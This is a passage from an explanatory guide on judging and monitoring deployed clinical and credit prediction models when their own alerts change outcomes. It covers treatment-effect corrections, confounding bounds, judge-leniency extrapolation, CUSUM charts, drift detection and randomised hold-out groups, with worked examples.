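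If staff treat nearly everyone with an alert, few untreated patients remain to show how the treated patients would have fared without treatment. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) shows that an analyst can't use data collected while a system is in use to determine what would have happened without it, unless the institution randomises its use or the analyst adds assumptions. Ansari and colleagues add an estimate of how much the treatment changes the outcome.

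Let D be the event and A an alert, and write D⁰ for the event as it would have occurred without the model. The model's causal effect on the event rate is CE = P(D) − P(D⁰). Both rates are averages over patients with and without an alert:

P(D) = P(D|A) P(A) + P(D|no A) P(no A)

P(D⁰) = P(D⁰|A) P(A) + P(D⁰|no A) P(no A)

If the model affects care only through its alerts, patients without one fare the same either way, so the last terms of the two lines are equal. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

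CE = [P(D|A) − P(D⁰|A)] × P(A)

Underlying PPV is P(D⁰|A), so rearranging gives

underlying PPV = P(D|A) − CE / P(A)

Underlying sensitivity is 1 minus the share of events that would have occurred in patients without an alert:

underlying sensitivity = 1 − P(D|no A) P(no A) / [P(D) − CE]

In year one at the invented hospital, 3% of all patients deteriorated instead of 5%, so CE is −0.02. Of the 10% of patients who had an alert, 20% deteriorated. Underlying PPV is therefore 0.20 + 0.02/0.10, or 40%. The 100 patients who deteriorated without an alert were 1% of all patients, so underlying sensitivity is 1 − 0.01/0.05, or 80%. Both figures match those in the first section.

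NPV needs no correction under the same assumption, because it uses only patients without an alert, whose outcomes the model hasn't changed. But doctors may treat a patient less readily when no alert appears. Suppose this had caused 20 extra deteriorations among the 9,000 patients without an alert in year one. Observed NPV would be 98.7% instead of 98.9%, CE would be −0.018, and the formulas would give a PPV of 38% and a sensitivity of 76%. The errors are small here, but they would grow with the number of patients who lost treatment.

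### Where the effect estimate comes from

Nobody can observe CE directly. Ansari and colleagues calculate it from treatment rates before and after deployment:

CE = (effect per treated patient after × share treated after) − (effect per treated patient before × share treated before)

The hypothetical hospital treated nobody before deployment. If staff then treated 800 of the 10,000 patients and averted 200 events, the effect per treated patient is −200/800, or −0.25. Since staff treated 8% of patients, CE is −0.25 × 0.08, or −0.02.

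This works better than the fixed correction in the first section, which divided every observed PPV by one half and got year two badly wrong. If staff stop treating, the logged treatment rate is zero, so CE is also zero and the observed PPV of 30% is correctly left unchanged.

It is less reliable if staff keep treating patients while the model gets worse. In that version of year two, only 300 of the alerted patients would have deteriorated without treatment, and staff averted 150 events. An analyst who still assumed an effect of −0.25 per treated patient would calculate a PPV of 35% instead of the true 30%, because treating people at lower risk prevents fewer events. Ansari and colleagues say a treatment's effect often doesn't change over time, so a hospital needs to estimate it only once. They accept that this may need checking. The effect may change less among patients with the same features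 than it does on average, but it could still change if the relation between features and risk drifts.

The effect itself could come from a trial or from hospital records. A simple comparison of treated and untreated patients in the records can get even the direction wrong, because doctors tend to treat the sickest. Analysts therefore adjust for everything that influenced both treatment and outcome, which brings back the need for exchangeability. Ansari and colleagues show what happens when the adjustment is incomplete. If the estimated effect per treated patient is wrong by the same amount b before and after deployment, the error in PPV has the size

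b × (increase in the share of patients treated) / P(A)

For the invented hospital, this is b × 0.08/0.10. Estimating the effect as −0.20 instead of −0.25 would give a PPV of 36% instead of 40%. They point out that the error nearly disappears where capacity is fixed, as in a full intensive care unit, because the model can't increase the number of patients treated. But a model there changes who gets a bed, so b may change too.

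Boeken and colleagues use treatment records differently. They look for a "domain pivot", a set of variables that accounts for all of the system's influence on the outcome and is measured both with and without the system. Here, it could be the patient's features and treatment. The analyst uses current data to estimate how often treated and untreated patients deteriorate, then weights those rates by how often doctors treated such patients before deployment. Suppose alerted patients now deteriorate in 15% of cases with treatment and 40% without, and doctors used to treat 20% of such patients unprompted. Without the model, 35% would deteriorate (0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 40%). The method fails if doctors choose whom to treat for unrecorded reasons, because the patients treated before and after deployment would then differ in ways the analyst can't see.

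### How far the correction can be trusted

Ansari and colleagues tested their formulas in four scenarios, using a million simulated patients treated by 100 simulated clinicians. The scenarios ranged from a treatment introduced along with the model to an existing treatment that another new tool was promoting at the same time. Estimated sensitivity, specificity and PPV stayed close to their true values in all four. The estimates were least stable at high thresholds, where few patients have an alert and the PPV formula divides by a number close to zero.

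The simulations leave out some of the hardest cases. The simulated clinicians had no private information that influenced whom they treated, so hidden confounding never arose. In two scenarios they treated patients less when no alert appeared, which contradicts the assumption behind the NPV formula, but the results don't include NPV. When another tool also promotes the treatment, the method uses the event rate from before deployment for patients without an alert, instead of the current rate. If the model has since begun to miss more patients, the old rate won't reflect that.

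Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that exchangeability can't be tested. They also limit the method to yes-or-no outcomes, models that influence clinicians only through alerts, and one prediction per patient, which excludes a score that a ward monitor updates every hour.

Even where the method applies, the result depends heavily on the treatment effect. The 200 events recorded among alerted patients in year one are compatible with very different models:

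| Share of events that treatment averts | Events without treatment | Underlying PPV | Underlying sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 267 | 27% | 73% |
| One half | 400 | 40% | 80% |
| Three quarters | 800 | 80% | 89% |

A small error in the assumed share of events averted matters more when the treatment is more effective. Raising the share from 50% to 55% changes PPV from 40% to 44%, but raising it from 75% to 80% changes PPV from 80% to 100%. An assessor should therefore report the estimate for the whole plausible range of treatment effects. If a trial estimated that treatment averts between 40% and 60% of events, the corrected PPV would lie between 33% and 50%, before accounting for chance variation in the 200 events.

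### Allowing for limited hidden differences

Reweighting assumes that refused applicants would default as often as accepted applicants with the same features, while the worst-case range assumes nothing about their default rate. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, let the assessor choose an assumption between these extremes. In one version, the assessor chooses two multiples of the default rate among similar accepted applicants and assumes that the refused applicants' rate lies between them.

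The bank accepted 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 5% of those accepted defaulted. Assuming all 1,000 look alike on paper, if the refused applicants are at least as risky as the accepted ones but at most twice as risky, between 20 and 40 of the 400 refused would have defaulted if accepted.

| | Worst case | Between 1 and 2 times as risky | Equally risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default rate among all applicants | 3% to 43% | 5% to 7% | 5% |
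| Share of defaulters the bank refused | 0% to 93% | 40% to 57% | 40% |

With real data, the analyst applies the limit separately to each kind of applicant, so the estimated default rate for refused applicants rises with their recorded risk. Rambachan and colleagues prefer to limit differences in outcomes because the usual alternative, limiting how strongly hidden factors influenced past decisions, requires assumptions about how people made those decisions. A loan, for example, can depend on both the bank's decision to offer it and the applicant's decision to accept it.

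They applied this to 372,346 applications for personal loans at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia from 2017 to 2019. About a third led to a loan, and 2% of those loans defaulted within five months. They built a credit score from the loans that went ahead and estimated how well it would perform on all applications, assuming that the others were at least as risky as similar ones that led to loans. If the risk was the same, the score's AUC was 0.637. If the others could be up to 1.5 times as risky, the AUC could be anywhere from 0.575, which is little better than chance, to 0.705, which is moderately good.

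The average squared difference between score and outcome was 0.143 assuming no hidden differences, and between 0.138 and 0.182 if the other applications could be up to twice as risky. These errors are puzzlingly large. If 2% of borrowers default, predicting 2% for everyone gives an error of about 0.02, so either the score greatly exaggerated the risk or the sample used to test it had far more defaults than the loans as a whole. The results are therefore more useful for showing how quickly the range widens as larger hidden differences are allowed than for judging how good the score was.

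The repayment data can't show whether the right limit is 1.5 or 2, but an assessor can look for the limit at which a conclusion would fail. By the same measure of error, the score was 24% less accurate for applicants with below-median incomes than for the rest. The ranges for the two income groups began to overlap only when applications without a loan could be 1.69 times as risky as similar ones with a loan. Someone who doubts the gap would have to argue that hidden differences are at least that large. The gap also depended on the choice of measure, since it did not appear at all when the researchers used AUC.

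An analyst can sometimes use outside information instead of guessing the limit. If a credit bureau records whether refused applicants defaulted on a credit card, the analyst can assume that card and loan defaults agree as often for refused applicants as for accepted ones. Suppose 8% of refused applicants defaulted on a card, and card and loan defaults disagree for 5% of accepted applicants. Then between 3% and 13% of refused applicants would have defaulted on the loan.

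Random assignment of decision-makers also narrows the range. The lenient judge from the earlier example released 900 of 1,000 defendants, and 135 of them failed to appear. Her cases were a random sample, so if all defendants were released, between 13.5% and 23.5% would fail to appear. The stricter judge's cases alone would give a range from 8.4% to 38.4%.

### Extrapolating across decision-makers

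*Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2025) uses differences in leniency between judges to get a single estimate of the misconduct rate for all defendants. If a judge were assigned cases at random and released everyone, the misconduct rate among her defendants would estimate the rate for all defendants. No such judge exists, but an analyst can plot the misconduct rate among each judge's released defendants against her release rate and extend the line to 100%.

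Suppose four judges release 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of their defendants, and misconduct among those released is 20%, 22%, 24% and 26%. A straight line through these points reaches 28% at full release, which implies that 46% of the defendants jailed by the most lenient judge would have committed misconduct if released. If the true share were 80%, the overall rate would be 31.4%, and the four points could not rule that out. The estimate is therefore more reliable when some judges release nearly everyone.

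To evaluate a score s, let Y be 1 for misconduct and 0 otherwise. The average squared error is

E[(Y − s)²] = E[Y] − 2E[sY] + E[s²]

where E means the average over all defendants. The last term needs no outcomes. For the first two, the analyst can calculate the average among each judge's released defendants and extend both lines to full release. The same approach gives sensitivity, by extrapolating how often an alert and misconduct occur together and dividing by the misconduct rate.

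In the working version of the article, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) analysed arraignments in New York City from 2008 to 2013. Judges released 72% of defendants, and 30% of those missed court or were rearrested. Some judges released 85% or more. A model fitted with this correction had an average squared error about 12.5% lower than one fitted only to released defendants. Scores were 2.5 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The correction did little to reduce this gap, and removing it took a separate adjustment to the model's inputs.

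The improvement in accuracy is also an estimate. The researchers used the same extrapolated averages to fit the corrected model and to measure its error, so a wrong extrapolation could affect both. They got similar results with other extrapolation methods, which is reassuring but not a substitute for observing the missing outcomes.

Unlike contraction, this method doesn't require judges to agree on which defendants are riskiest. It does require that defendants be assigned to judges effectively at random. In New York, defendants' recorded characteristics were similar across judges once the researchers accounted for court and time. The method also assumes that judges affect misconduct only by deciding whom to release. If lenient judges also sent more reminders about court dates, the line would mix the effect of the reminders with the risk of the people released.

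A hospital could use the idea in reverse. Suppose shift schedules assign alerted patients to doctors more or less at random, and doctors who treat 90%, 70% and 50% of their alerted patients see 17.5%, 22.5% and 27.5% of all their alerted patients deteriorate. Extending this linear trend to a doctor who treats nobody gives 40%, the invented hospital's underlying PPV. But that estimate extrapolates far below the lowest observed treatment rate, and doctors who treat more of their patients may also give better care in other ways.

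### Choosing a method

The choice depends on why outcomes are missing or altered, and on what else the institution knows.

| Gap in the record | Method | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Staff tested or accepted people for recorded reasons | Reweighting | Some outcomes for every kind of person |
| The same, and the model is moving to a new population | Reweighting for selection and population together | Features of the new population, and the same risk for the same features in both places |
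| Alerts prompted treatment | Correction for the treatment effect | A treatment log, a credible effect estimate, and no effect on patients without alerts |
| Staff used information that nobody recorded | Bounds on hidden differences | A defensible limit, or a proxy outcome |
| Staff used unrecorded information, but cases reached them at random | Extrapolation across decision-makers | Some who almost always make the decision that reveals the outcome |
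| A strict threshold left nobody below it with an outcome | Worst-case range, or bounds based on outside data | New outcomes from below the threshold if the range is too wide |

One institution may need several of these methods. The bank in the earlier inventory could use bounds for the applicants it refused, but it would also need to estimate how many defaults the higher interest rate caused.

The precision needed depends on the decision. If the invented hospital would replace its model only when underlying PPV fell below 25%, the year-one range of 27% to 80% is enough to justify keeping it. If the cut-off were 35%, the hospital would need to know whether treatment averts more than 43% of events, and a better estimate of the treatment effect would be worth obtaining.

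## Monitoring for change and finding its cause

The estimates in the previous section describe a model over one period, such as a year. A hospital using a model daily also needs to notice when it gets worse, preferably before the year is over. Running a separate test for a decline every month is a poor way to do this, because chance alone will eventually produce a bad month. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the months are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in two years is 71%.

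Model performance declines often enough to be worth monitoring. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), Vela and colleagues reported that performance degraded over time in 91% of 128 pairs of model and dataset. That figure includes pairs whose performance got only slightly worse, so it isn't the share of deployed models that fail. The pairs also aren't 128 independent tests, because they reuse the same datasets with different models. And because the tests used historical data, they can't show what happens when people act on the predictions.

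In sequential monitoring, an analyst updates a statistic with each new batch of outcomes and raises an alarm when it crosses a control limit. A higher limit reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real changes.

### A cumulative-sum chart, step by step

A popular version is the cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which Page introduced in 1954. Suppose the invented hospital has 20 alerts a week and, for the moment, can see which alerted patients would have deteriorated without treatment. Its underlying PPV is 40%, so it expects 8 events a week, and it decides that it could tolerate 7 (35%). Each week the analyst adds the shortfall to a running sum, which never goes below zero:

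new sum = max(0, old sum + 7 − events this week)

Without the floor at zero, a long period of good performance would lower the sum so far that it could hide a later decline. In the table below, PPV falls to 30% at the start of week 5, and the chart raises an alarm when the sum reaches 10.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
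| Events in 20 alerts | 9 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Shortfall from 7 | −2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Running sum | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 10 |

The alarm comes in the eighth week of the decline. No single week would have been enough to reveal the decline, since even a week as bad as the worst, with 4 events, would happen about one week in 20 if PPV were still 40%. The chart also shows roughly when the change happened, because the sum was last at zero in week 4.

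For this chart, the choice of limit works out roughly as follows:

| Limit | Average time to a false alarm | Average delay when PPV falls to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 months | 6 weeks |
| 10 | 8 years | 10 weeks |
| 15 | 70 years | 15 weeks |

The delays assume that the hospital learns each outcome immediately. If the outcome is readmission within 30 days, every alarm comes a month later.

The hospital recorded a PPV of 20% in year one, or 4 events a week, so a chart with an expected count of 7 a week would raise an alarm within about four weeks, even though nothing was wrong with the model. The analyst could lower the expected count to 3.5 to suit the record. The chart would then usually raise no alarm in year one, but it would also raise none in year two, when the observed PPV rose to 30% although the model had got worse.

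### Three things to monitor in a readmission model

*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) works through these choices for the readmission model from the first section. The clinician either books a follow-up appointment within five days or sends the patient home without one. The model predicts the risk of readmission under each option, and the hospital originally approved it based on its PPV and NPV.

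They compare three criteria. The first requires average PPV and NPV to stay above set minimums under each option. The second requires the same within subgroups chosen in advance, such as men and women. The third rules out over-confident predictions for any kind of patient, meaning predicted risks that are more extreme than the true risk by more than a set tolerance.

For the first two criteria, the chart uses the reweighting from the previous section. To check PPV under one option, each patient whom the model predicts will be readmitted under that option adds

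c − (1/p if the patient got that option and was readmitted, otherwise 0)

where c is the minimum PPV and p is the patient's chance of getting that option. If c is 35% and only one patient in ten gets the option, a patient usually adds 0.35 to the sum but occasionally subtracts 9.65. With a true PPV of 40%, these contributions have 16 times the variance they would have if every patient got the option. The chart therefore needs a much higher limit to avoid false alarms, and it reacts more slowly.

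The third criterion avoids dividing by p. A patient with a predicted risk above 50% contributes the predicted risk minus the outcome (1 for a readmission, 0 otherwise), less the tolerance, to the sum. A patient with a predicted risk below 50% contributes the outcome minus the predicted risk, less the tolerance. If the model gives 100 patients a 70% risk, 60 are readmitted, and the tolerance is 2 percentage points, these patients add 70 − 60 − 2 = 8 to the sum. However, few managers will know what a sum of 8 means, whereas they may already know the model's PPV.

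The data can come from ordinary care, where clinicians choose freely, or from patients whose follow-up the hospital randomises with known probabilities.

| Criterion | Needed with ordinary care | Needed with randomised follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Average PPV and NPV | Exchangeability, positivity, and a first phase spent learning how clinicians choose | Positivity, which the design can guarantee |
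| PPV and NPV by subgroup | The same, plus starting values for each subgroup | Positivity, plus starting values for each subgroup |
| Over-confident risks | Exchangeability | Neither |

Feng and colleagues simulated all six combinations, along with a naive chart of observed PPV and NPV. They set the limits to allow a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients, or about 23% a year at a hospital that scores 10,000 patients a year. After patient 500, they changed the relation between features and readmission by 10 or 20 percentage points, either for patients who got follow-up or for those who didn't. The change affected everyone, a subgroup that the charts were tracking, or a subgroup that only partly overlapped with the tracked one.

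The naive chart's speed varied widely between settings. It was the fastest to raise an alarm when the change affected everyone, but only because observed PPV had already dropped when the hospital deployed the model, which left the chart closer to an alarm before the change happened. In some other settings it was among the slowest. Of the charts that adjusted for treatment, those that tested for over-confident risks were consistently the most likely to detect the change, and their advantage tended to be larger when the change was small or affected few patients. Whether charts of average values or charts of subgroup values ranked second depended on how many patients the change affected and whether the analyst had chosen the right subgroup.

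Randomising follow-up sped up detection when the change affected patients who got follow-up, because randomisation assigned it to more patients than clinicians did. For the same reason, it slowed detection when the change affected patients who went without. For the over-confidence criterion, randomised data and data from ordinary care gave similar results. Feng and colleagues conclude that monitoring over-confidence with data from ordinary care is a reasonable strategy here, though the hospital might first have to recalibrate the model, because an alarm wouldn't indicate a decline if the model was over-confident from the beginning.

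According to the appendix to their preprint, Feng and colleagues set limits for the average and subgroup charts that made them more sensitive than usual, so the over-confidence chart did better even though the comparison favored the others. But the simulated clinicians based their decisions only on the model's predictions. If the model predicted that follow-up would cut a patient's risk by 50 percentage points, they booked it 95% of the time. Real clinicians also see things that nobody records, so exchangeability, which the recommended strategy relies on and the simulation guaranteed, may not hold in practice.

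### When altered treatment can be ignored

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, examine whether a hospital can monitor only its untreated patients, whose outcomes treatment hasn't altered. They show that this fails for overall measures such as AUC, because untreated patients mostly have low scores, but can work for calibration, which is assessed among patients with the same score. If staff start treating more of the patients with a score of 40%, fewer untreated patients will have that score, but their event rate need not change.

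Using untreated patients to track changes in risk requires one of two conditions. The first is that treated and untreated patients with the same score (and the same values of any other recorded features that guide treatment) are exchangeable, meaning they would have the same risk without treatment. The second is that any bias from doctors' use of unrecorded information stays constant over time. Suppose 40% of all patients with a certain score would deteriorate without treatment, but only 30% of the untreated ones do, because doctors treat those who look sicker. If the risk without treatment then rises to 50% overall and 40% among the untreated, the rate among the untreated is 10 percentage points too low both times, but its 10-point rise matches the overall rise.

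The bias cancels only if the analyst subtracts one rate from the other. The odds rise by a factor of 1.50 for all patients and 1.56 for untreated ones. A chart that relies on the second condition must therefore track changes in risk rather than changes in odds.

The second condition fails if doctors change how they use their private information. For example, they might notice that the model has become unreliable and rely more on their own impressions. Feng and colleagues simulated a version of this in which the change in treatment hid part of the model's decline. In the worst case, when the two changes happened at once, the chart's chance of detecting the decline dropped by 30%.

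The false alarm rate also depended on the model and on how many initial patients the chart had for its baseline. The target was 10%, and charts with few initial patients exceeded it. For a simple regression model that its developers kept retraining on stable data, the alarm rate was close to 10% when the chart tracked risk and 16% when it tracked log odds. For gradient-boosted trees, a more flexible kind of model, the rates were 19% and 24%. Some of the alarms for the trees had a real cause, since recalibration hadn't kept the trees perfectly calibrated.

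Monitoring gets harder when staff trust the model, because they leave fewer patients with high scores untreated. With 20 alerts a week, the chart in the first example needed about 200 alerted patients to detect a fall in PPV to 30%. If staff treat 80% of alerted patients, 4 a week remain untreated, and the same chart, using only those patients, would take about a year. If they treat 95%, one a week remains and it would take nearly four years.

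In the 2022 simulations, greater staff trust in the predictions substantially delayed detection when risk changed most among high-risk patients. It had little effect when risk changed equally at both ends of the scale. It may have sped up detection slightly in that case, because more of the monitored patients had low scores, where the change was large. An analyst who monitors untreated patients should therefore consider which patients' risk is most likely to change. If staff nearly always treat those patients, the hospital needs another source of data, such as patients whose predictions it withholds at random.

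Feng and colleagues also tried their chart on past records from the University of California, San Francisco, using a model of nausea and vomiting after surgery. They counted patients who received fewer than two anti-nausea drugs as untreated. Monitoring began in December 2019. The statistic started rising in May 2020, and the alarm came late that year. They list three possible causes, which the chart couldn't distinguish: the anaesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed who had surgery, and infection had affected patients' health.

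### Warnings before the outcomes arrive

An analyst who can't wait for outcomes can still monitor inputs and scores, for example by checking how many values are missing, how old the laboratory results are, whether the mix of patients has changed and how many patients trigger an alert.

*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem that such a check can catch. The University Hospital of Bern uses a model called BEACON to warn of circulatory and respiratory failure in intensive care. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, BEACON's average score was 0.18 if their last test for lactate, a blood marker of circulatory failure, was less than two hours old, and 0.01 if it was more than 22 hours old. The model had apparently learned to use a recent test as a sign that doctors were worried.

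BEACON's developers looked for this effect before deployment and found only a minor one, but they had excluded periods with missing lactate or blood pressure readings. Checking the age of the lactate results would immediately show whether stale readings had become more common. The scores alone would be misleading because they would also fall if patients were getting healthier.

The model may also affect how recent its inputs are. Staff ordered a lactate test within four hours of 74% of circulatory alarms, compared with 60% in similar periods without an alarm. Noori and colleagues point out that a patient's deterioration could have prompted both the alarm and the test, so the difference doesn't prove that the alarms caused the extra testing.

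It is also possible to estimate performance from the scores themselves. If the model is calibrated, then

estimated PPV = average score among alerted patients

estimated sensitivity = sum of scores among alerted patients / sum of scores among all patients

Suppose 200 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have low blood pressure, which gives them a score of 40% and triggers an alert. The other 800 have a score of 5%. The formulas give a PPV of 40% and a sensitivity of 67% (80 of the 120 expected cases). Then better fluid treatment on the ward helps patients with low blood pressure, while a new infection that leaves blood pressure normal until late begins to spread.

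| | Estimated from scores | Actual, before | Actual, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events among 200 with low blood pressure | 80 | 80 | 40 |
| Events among 800 others | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| PPV | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 67% | 67% | 33% |

The inputs, the scores, the number of alerts and the total number of events have not changed. PPV and sensitivity have both halved, but no check on inputs or scores could detect the drop.

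Any estimate made without outcomes has to assume something about how inputs relate to outcomes. Here it assumes that the event rate among people with a given score still equals the score. This can fail even if the risk for each kind of patient stays the same. If a score of 40% covers equal numbers of younger patients with a 30% risk and older patients with a 50% risk, it is calibrated only for that mix. If older patients become three-quarters of the group, 45% of the group will have the event. The model must therefore be calibrated for each kind of patient who might become more common.

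The assumption failed badly at the Mount Sinai Health System in New York, which uses a model from Epic Systems, a maker of health records software, to predict which patients will miss appointments. For evening appointments, the average predicted risk was 31.7%, but patients missed 58.5% of them. Women's health made up 42.2% of evening appointments and only 5.9% of the rest. An input check would have flagged this difference, but an estimate based on the scores would still have put the no-show rate at 31.7%. Evening appointments accounted for only 2,122 of the 2.9 million predictions, so the error hardly affected the overall figures.

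During severe weather, patients missed more appointments and the same model's AUC fell by up to 0.084 from an average of 0.646. A forecast of bad weather would have given earlier warning of the drop than any statistic calculated from the scores.

Performativity can also break the assumption, because when staff treat patients in response to a score, they change the event rate at that score. Suppose the invented hospital's model had given its alerted patients the same scores in both years. The estimated PPV would have been 40% both times, which equals underlying PPV in year one but is 10 points too high in year two. The estimate would not have matched PPV in use in either year. Estimates from scores therefore work best as early warnings, to be checked once outcomes arrive.

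### Separating the model's effects from outside change

An ordinary drift detector responds to change whatever its cause. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes a detector designed to detect only drift caused by predictions. It applies when predictions affect who comes forward, for example when a bank that approves one kind of applicant attracts more of them.

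The detector temporarily replaces the model's predictions with a fixed pattern. It divides a feature such as income into bands and predicts "yes" for every other band and "no" for the rest. After a set number of cases, it swaps the "yes" and "no" bands. Within each trial, it compares the first cases with the last to see whether a class has become more common where it was predicted than where it wasn't. A statistical test then combines the results of all trials.

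The swap separates the two causes. Suppose half of a bank's creditworthy applicants have low incomes. If the bank approves only low-income applicants for a while, the low-income share of creditworthy applicants might rise to 56%. The bank then approves only high-income applicants. If the share falls back to 50%, the approvals probably caused the change. If it rises to 62%, the cause is probably outside the bank, because the trend continued despite the swap.

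In simulations with 100,000 cases per run, the detector usually found strong feedback, but it missed weak feedback, especially when the trials were short. When predictions had no effect, it falsely reported feedback in 0% to 20% of runs, depending on the experiment. The test used a significance level of 1%, so 20% is far too high, although Gower-Winter and colleagues call these rates low.

They also tried two ordinary detectors alongside a simple model that caused feedback. The one that monitors the data directly detected all but the weakest feedback, though it couldn't have shown whether the model was responsible. The one that monitors errors detected none, because the feedback made the model more accurate.

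The checkerboard method relies on outside changes not being synchronized with the swaps. Sudden changes that came more often than the swaps greatly reduced its detection rate, and a group that gradually moved from one band to another could cause a false detection. In tests on real datasets with simulated feedback, the method worked well for loans and water quality but failed for credit-card fraud, where only 0.172% of cases were fraudulent. Nobody has tested it on data with real feedback.

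It also requires deliberately wrong predictions. A website might accept that for a few thousand recommendations, but a hospital can't assign patient alerts in a checkerboard pattern. The method would not detect the invented hospital's problem, because the alerts there changed what happened to patients, not which patients arrived.

Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, offer a way to think about both causes together. At time t, a deployed model θ produces data from the mixture

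D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) D(θ) + α_t P_t

Here D(θ) is the part of the population that responds to the model, P_t is the part that changes for outside reasons, and α_t is P_t's share of the population. All change comes from the model when α_t is 0, and none does when α_t is 1.

Lee and Zrnic use this to study retraining. A larger outside part makes it easier for retraining to settle on one model, because less of the data reacts to each new model. But if the outside part keeps changing, so does the model that retraining should settle on. In their simulations of credit scoring, a large outside part helped when it stayed fixed and hurt when it varied randomly.

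The formula alone does not identify the cause of a change, because the analysis takes α_t as given. Suppose α_t is 0.2 and the overall default rate rises from 5% to 6%. The rate could have risen from 5% to 10% in the outside part, or from 5% to 6.25% in the responsive part. Either change alone would raise the overall rate to 6%. α_t is also usually unknown.

Running two versions of the model side by side provides more information. Lee and Zrnic mention splitting a population in half as a practical form of one of their algorithms, which uses the comparison to improve the model. The same design can help find the cause of drift. Suppose a bank lends to everyone, uses a model only to set interest rates, and assigns applicants at random to one of two versions:

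| | Defaults in January | Defaults in June |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Version B | 5.8% | 6.8% |

The difference of 0.8 percentage points within each month is due to the model version, since both groups faced the same economy. The rise of one percentage point from January to June happened under both versions, so something outside the model probably caused it.

That last step assumes borrowers respond to each version in June as they did in January. Lee and Zrnic's formula assumes this too, so at the invented hospital it would count the effect of staff ignoring alerts as outside change. The comparison also assumes one group's version doesn't affect the other group, which would be untrue if applicants compared offers. It measures only the difference between two versions, not the effect of having a model at all.

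### What to check after an alarm

An alarm only reports a change in the numbers. Hospitals and banks rarely have a side-by-side comparison running when one goes off, so someone has to look for the cause in the records. It makes sense to begin with checks that are quick and whose results affect how to read the later ones:

| Check | What to compare with the period before the alarm | Examples of causes |
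|---|---|---|
| 1. Data pipeline | Missing values, units, age of test results, software versions, alert rules | Stale lactate readings |
| 2. Treatment rates | How often staff act, with and without an alert, at each score | Staff stop responding to alerts |
| 3. Population | Which people receive a score, and their features | Clinicians use the model only for difficult cases |
| 4. Outcome recording | Testing rates, definitions, delays, a sample of case files | Alerts prompt doctors to record more diagnoses |
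| 5. Model | Event rates among similar untreated people with the same score | The relation between features and risk has changed |

Suppose observed PPV at the invented hospital falls from 20% to 15% and the chart raises an alarm. In the version of year one with a treatment log, staff treated 800 of the 1,000 alerted patients, of whom 15% deteriorated, compared with 40% of the untreated. If staff now treat all 1,000, observed PPV falls to 15% even though the model is as good as before. The same fall occurs if staff still treat 800 but the model's underlying PPV has dropped to 30%. The chart looks the same in both cases, but anyone with the treatment log can tell them apart in a few minutes.

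If treatment rates haven't changed, the analyst checks whether the patient population has, for example by reweighting this year's patients to match last year's mix. If that brings observed PPV back to 20%, the patients have changed, and the hospital has to decide whether the model is still good enough for them. If it doesn't, the analyst checks the outcomes next. Feng and colleagues mention that a hospital may be more likely to readmit emergency patients whom the model previously called high-risk. The model can then appear to improve because staff use its predictions to decide the outcome.

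Comparing untreated patients with the same score comes last because errors in the earlier steps would distort the comparison. If clinicians have started using the model on different patients, or the laboratory reports results in new units, the same score no longer refers to the same kind of patient. Suppose the event rate among untreated alerted patients has fallen from 40% to 30%. If nothing else has changed, including how staff choose whom to leave untreated, the model is the most likely explanation. The hospital should consider recalibrating or retraining it only at this point.

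Some alarms have no lasting cause. Noori and colleagues used a CUSUM chart in Bern to track the difference in BEACON's AUC between men and women over 18-day periods. The difference for circulatory failure once reached 0.311, which pushed the chart's statistic to 0.231, just above its warning limit of 0.225. The statistic then fell. Noori and colleagues attribute the spike to the small number of patients in some periods, which is plausible because the whole pilot included only 212 patients. Retraining the model in response would have fitted it to noise.

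Several causes can also coincide, as they may have in San Francisco in 2020. A dated list of changes to software, staffing, treatment guidelines and alert rules makes the causes easier to separate. In Bern, 16.5% of BEACON's alarms came within an hour of admission, when a doctor was usually already paying close attention, so the hospital stopped sending those alarms to physicians. Anyone who later notices a drop in alerts will need to know when the hospital made this change.

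## Withholding some predictions to keep a basis for comparison

Estimates and monitoring charts mostly use outcomes from people whose care the model may have influenced, so they depend on assumptions that the recorded data can't confirm. An institution can drop many of those assumptions by hiding the model's predictions for a randomly chosen group of people, called a hold-out group, so that staff can't act on those predictions.

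### What randomisation restores

Suppose the invented hospital now has 500 alerts a month. Its software still scores every patient, but it picks 25 alerts at random, stores them and doesn't show them to staff. After a little over seven months, the records look like this:

| | Alerts shown | Alerts withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 3,420 | 180 |
| Deteriorated | 684 (20%) | 72 (40%) |

At the moment of the alert, the two groups differ only by chance, including in ways nobody records, so the hold-out group's 40% estimates the underlying PPV, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Comparing it with the 20% shows that staff avert about half the events. In the first section, the hospital had only one recorded number from which to work out both the underlying PPV and the share of events averted. The hold-out group provides the second number it needed.

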